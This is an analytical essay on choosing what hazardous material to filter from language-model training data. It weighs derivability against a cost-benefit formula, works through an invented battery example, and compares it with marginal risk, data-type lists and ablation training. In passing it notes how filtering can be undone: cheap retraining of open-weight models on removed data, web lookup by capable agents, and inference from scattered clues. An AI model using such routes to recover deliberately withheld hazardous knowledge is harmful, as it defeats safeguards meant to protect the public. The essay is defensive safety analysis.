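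A developer would have to change Yang's design to test a filter. Yang removes the intermediate steps so that only fresh reasoning can succeed. A filter that keeps general science leaves many of those steps in the corpus, so the trial should leave them in too and remove only statements of the result itself. The developer could easily check the answer against the deleted page.

Models trained only on old text offer another way to test derivability. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. A tester could ask it to prove Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, which required only reasoning. The tester could then ask how long Pluto takes to orbit the sun, which nobody could have known before astronomers found Pluto in 1930. Telling a modern model to ignore everything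 after 1930 would not be an adequate substitute, because such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. But Talkie is small by current standards, so if it failed to prove the theorems, a stronger reasoner trained on the same text might still succeed.

Even a perfect trial would not be enough to decide what to remove, because removing a fact prevents little or no harm if the fact is harmless or anyone can find it with one search.

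### What a deletion is worth

A developer needs to know how much harm a deletion prevents and what it costs. For a single item in the training data,

value of removing it = *H* × (*p* − *q*) − *L*.

Here *H* is the harm a misuser could do with the item, *p* is the chance that the misuser obtains it if it stays in the training data, *q* is the chance if the developer removes it, and *L* is the loss to legitimate users.

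A misuser can obtain the item in several ways. The model may remember it from training (with probability *r*) or derive it (*d*). The model may look it up on the web (*w*). Somebody may measure it again (*m*), or the user may already have it and supply it to the model (*u*). If these routes succeed or fail independently, then with the item removed

*q* = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *w*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *u*).

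With the item left in, the misuser fails only if the model's memory fails as well, so *p* has the same form with an extra factor of (1 − *r*). Subtracting one from the other gives

*p* − *q* = *r*(1 − *d*)(1 − *w*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *u*).

Derivability appears here only as *d*. It does not affect *H*, and a fact that nobody could derive is still not worth removing if *w* or *u* is close to 1. For an open-weight model, *u* includes further training on the missing material. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, restoring what the filter had removed cost about 80 dollars in computing time even for the largest model, but it required having the sequences.

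Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use similar factors to decide whether publishing AI research would promote misuse. They ask whether attackers would discover the knowledge or share it among themselves anyway, and whether they could apply it. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. In the formula, *H* is low for people below that zone and *p* − *q* is low for people above it. A developer should therefore average over everyone who might misuse the model, not just the most skilled. A capable model also shifts the zone toward less skilled people, because it helps them apply what they find.

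The loss *L* falls mainly on neighbouring subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports this for a method that moves hazardous knowledge into a part of the model that the developer can remove. An average score across all subjects can hide this loss. Filtering single tokens, as Rathi and Radford do, can reduce it. But they also mention that a model may need to know something about a hazard to recognise a request it should refuse. Tests of subject knowledge would not detect the loss of this ability.

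### Three documents about a battery

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wanted to keep people from building one particular long-lasting battery cell. The corpus contains a textbook chapter on how lithium-ion cells work, a table of how long the cell lasted with different electrolytes and temperatures, and a news report that a company has made the design work. All the numbers below are invented. At first the model has no web access, so *w* is zero.

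| Document | *H* | *r* | *d* | *m* | *u* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook chapter | 40 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Table of measured conditions | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 |
| News report | 30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |

For the table of conditions, *p* − *q* is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.324, so removing the table is worth 100 × 0.324 − 5, or about 27.

Now suppose a stronger reasoner raises *d* to 0.95 for the chapter, 0.7 for the table and 0.2 for the news. It can estimate much of the table from data on other cells, but it has little evidence for guessing whether a company succeeded. Or suppose instead that the original model gets web access, and *w* is 0.95 for the chapter and the news but 0.6 for the table, because the table is in an obscure appendix.

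| Value of removing | Original model | Stronger reasoner | Web access | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook chapter | −11 | −19 | −20 | −20 |
| Table of measured conditions | 27 | 6 | 8 | −1 |
| News report | 13 | 11 | −1 | −1 |

With the original model, the developer should remove the table first and then the news, but with the stronger reasoner, the news should come first. If the model has web access, the news is not worth removing, because other sites carry it. With both the stronger reasoner and web access, none of the three documents is worth removing.

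Better laboratory methods can change the order too. Theory alone can't yet supply the table, because researchers still dispute how batteries degrade (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*). The usual alternative is to charge and discharge cells until they wear out, which Zhang and colleagues estimate would take 1,333 days for 123 large cells. Their own method took 33 days. It used public data on much smaller cells, and only the first 50 cycles from about half of the new ones, to predict the new cells' lifetimes with an average error of 7.2%.

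Choosing experiments well also saves time. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes an algorithm that picked about ten electrolytes to make and test, learned from the results, and picked again. After seven rounds, or about 70 experiments, it had found four new solvents that rivalled the best available. Robots can now mix electrolytes and assemble cells, so the main bottleneck, according to *ALBATROSS* (2025), is the long testing that follows. Zhang and colleagues shortened that testing.

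If such methods raised *m* for the table from 0.2 to 0.6, removing the table would be worth about 11 instead of 27, slightly less than the 13 for removing the news report. This would happen even if nobody's ability to derive anything had improved.

The derivability criterion correctly recommends keeping the chapter in all these examples, but for the wrong reason. Even if nobody could derive any of it (*d* = 0), removing it would be worth 40 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 20 = −2. The developer should keep it because so many people use it.

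These calculations hold *L* fixed, although legitimate users can also search the web or ask a model to derive what is missing. If their loss shrank in the same proportion as the harm prevented, a stronger reasoner would make the decision matter less but could never turn a worthwhile deletion into a bad one. The loss probably shrinks more slowly, because a battery engineer with fifty small questions a day can't wait for a derivation each time, while someone with a single harmful project may be willing to wait.

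### What can be said for the criterion

Supporters can reply that developers seldom know *L* for individual documents, and that generality is a reasonable guide to it. People in many jobs use a chapter on how batteries work, while very few need the lifetime of one cell at one temperature. A rule that spares general science will therefore usually spare the text with the largest *L*, even if the stated reason for the rule is that a model could rederive that text. But this reply makes derivability unnecessary, because a developer who wants to protect widely used text could measure how widely people use it.

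Testing derivability would take a lot of work, because a developer would need something like Yang's trial for each item. Counting hazardous terms took the least computation of the methods that Chen and colleagues tried, but it tests only vocabulary.

A better argument is that a deletion can be worthwhile even if it works only for a while. If the stronger reasoner arrives halfway through the battery model's period of use, and harm and loss are spread evenly over that period, removing the table is worth the average of 27 and 6, or about 17. Critics are right that what is derivable changes during a model's life, but a developer can allow for that by estimating how long each deletion will last.

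How much the delay helps depends on what defenders can do with it. Shevlane and Dafoe compare two kinds of security flaw. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. A few months' delay would help the software company a lot, but it would help the owners of thousands of buildings much less.

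The line is harder to manage for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its training data, tools or abilities as an agent change materially, and reviewing from time to time whether cumulative progress has changed the threshold for release. For open-weight models, these steps would help only with the next model. A developer planning an open release should therefore use the *d* of the strongest reasoner likely to be available while the model is in use.

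### Finding it again

People originally discovered everything in science without a language model, so a capable enough reasoner could presumably discover it again. History offers some support for this objection. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives familiar examples: Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection, inventors in three countries claimed the lightbulb, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patents for the telephone almost simultaneously. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) noted that scholars had been remarking on them for a century and a half. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises Merton's view as being that simultaneous discovery is the rule, and that when only one person made a discovery, somebody else would have made it slightly later.

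These cases fit the criterion better than the objection suggests. The inventors shared a general idea, and Thomas Edison's lamp need not have matched Joseph Swan's in its exact dimensions. If people keep rediscovering general ideas, deleting those ideas achieves little, as the criterion assumes. The inventors also had workshops where they could test one filament after another. A model that can only read and reason can't do this, so the inventors' success is evidence about *d* and *m* together. The objection is stronger when a model can direct experiments, as in the search for electrolytes.

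Web search is a more immediate problem, because a model does not have to rediscover a fact that it can find online. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models make good use of information they are given. Filtering still helps against a novice working alone, who may not know what to search for, but a capable agent can read the general literature, notice what is missing and search for it.

A more promising answer is to restrict access to the data at its source as well. Bloomfield and colleagues focus on newly created pathogen data, which officials could control before it becomes public. Approved researchers would send their code to a secure facility holding the data, and only checked results would leave. This would lower *w* and *u* as well as *r*, and would make it harder to retrain an open-weight model on the missing data. It would do little about data that is already public.

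A developer also has to decide whether to count other developers' models among the sources a misuser could consult. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and each argues that filtering is useless because a misuser could use the other company's model. If both act on this argument, neither filters, and a misuser can get the information from either model. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the equivalent argument about publication, that somebody else will soon publish the same result. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A sensible compromise is to count models that people have already downloaded, since nobody can withdraw those, but not models whose developers could still decide to filter.

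### Facts that are harmless until someone combines them

The formula values each document separately, which is a mistake if a model can combine several. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can do this by training them only on thousands of statements of how far "City 50337", a made-up name for Paris, was from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The distance from Sydney alone places the city somewhere on a huge circle. A second distance normally narrows this to two points, and a third determines which is correct. After training, GPT-3.5 could often say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France and what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning.

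If a filter had removed every page that named the city but kept the distances, the model could have recovered the name. The results were unreliable, and the models failed on some of the harder tasks, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. Today's models are much stronger than either.

Supporters can point out that the conditions were favourable. GPT-3.5 was trained on 5,045 statements about each hidden city, in a training set that contained little else. The clues to a real hazard would be fewer, in different formats, and scattered among hundreds of millions of unrelated documents. When the researchers instead gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the statements in a prompt, it essentially failed to identify the cities. But they did not let it reason in writing, and a current model that was allowed to could probably do the calculation easily.

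Derivability is most useful when a project needs every one of several facts. The developer then doesn't have to remove them all, because removing one is enough if nobody can get it back. Suppose the battery project needs the textbook chapter, the table and the supplier of a certain additive. The developer could keep the chapter, which would be the greatest loss, and compare how easily a misuser could recover each of the other two. Derivability is one part of that comparison. The supplier's name can't be derived but may be printed on the bottle, so removing the table might still be the better choice.

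### Other ways to choose

One alternative is to judge a document by how much help it adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes this approach for whole models. It calls the measure marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with existing technology or closed models. Applied to documents, this corresponds to *H* × (*p* − *q*), which, unlike the derivability criterion, takes lookup and measurement into account. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues show how a developer might quantify it in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. Their hypothetical developer has testers attack the safeguards, estimates the effort needed to get past them, and feeds the estimate into a model of the help that misusers receive.

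Marginal risk does not include the loss to legitimate users. It can also add up unnoticed, as Tse and colleagues warn, since a hundred releases that each add a little risk may together add a lot. Similarly, if ten pages contain the same table, removing only one prevents almost no harm, so a reviewer who judged each page separately would keep all ten.

Another approach is to compare harm with benefit. Bloomfield and colleagues intend their data levels to have progressively higher ratios of risk to benefit. With the original battery model, the harm prevented divided by the loss is 0.45 for the chapter, 6.5 for the table and 7.3 for the news. A ratio above 1 means that a deletion is worthwhile, as does a positive value in the formula. However, the news ranks first by ratio, while the table ranks first by the formula. The order doesn't matter if a developer can remove both. A developer who has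 to choose among many small documents, and can accept only a limited total loss, can prevent close to the most harm possible by removing those with the highest ratios first. Benefits also change. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because sharing it quickly could then save lives.

Lists of named data types are the easiest to apply, and two reviewers with the same list should usually reach the same decision. For the battery, the list might say "cycle-life measurements for cells of this design". Writing the list is difficult because, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, a model that generalises well from other types of data could get around it. Whoever writes the list therefore has to judge the derivability of a whole type of data in advance, and that judgement can go out of date.

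The most direct method is to compare models trained with and without the data, as the filtering experiments did. This avoids having to decide whether a fact is a law or guess how well a model can reason. It measures the combined effect of everything the filter left behind, including copies it missed. If the testers give both models the tools a misuser would have, the comparison also accounts for what the models could look up. Testing both models on neighbouring subjects gives an estimate of *L*, which matters because Casper and colleagues list unintended effects on other domains as an open question.

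Its main drawback is the cost of training. With 20 types of data, a developer needs 21 training runs to test removing each one, and more than a million (2²⁰) to test every combination. Small models are cheaper to train but may be a poor guide to larger ones. A developer could afford to test only a few types of data this way. The best ones to test are those where reviewers disagree most about whether a model could infer the removed data from the rest, because a list is most likely to be wrong there.
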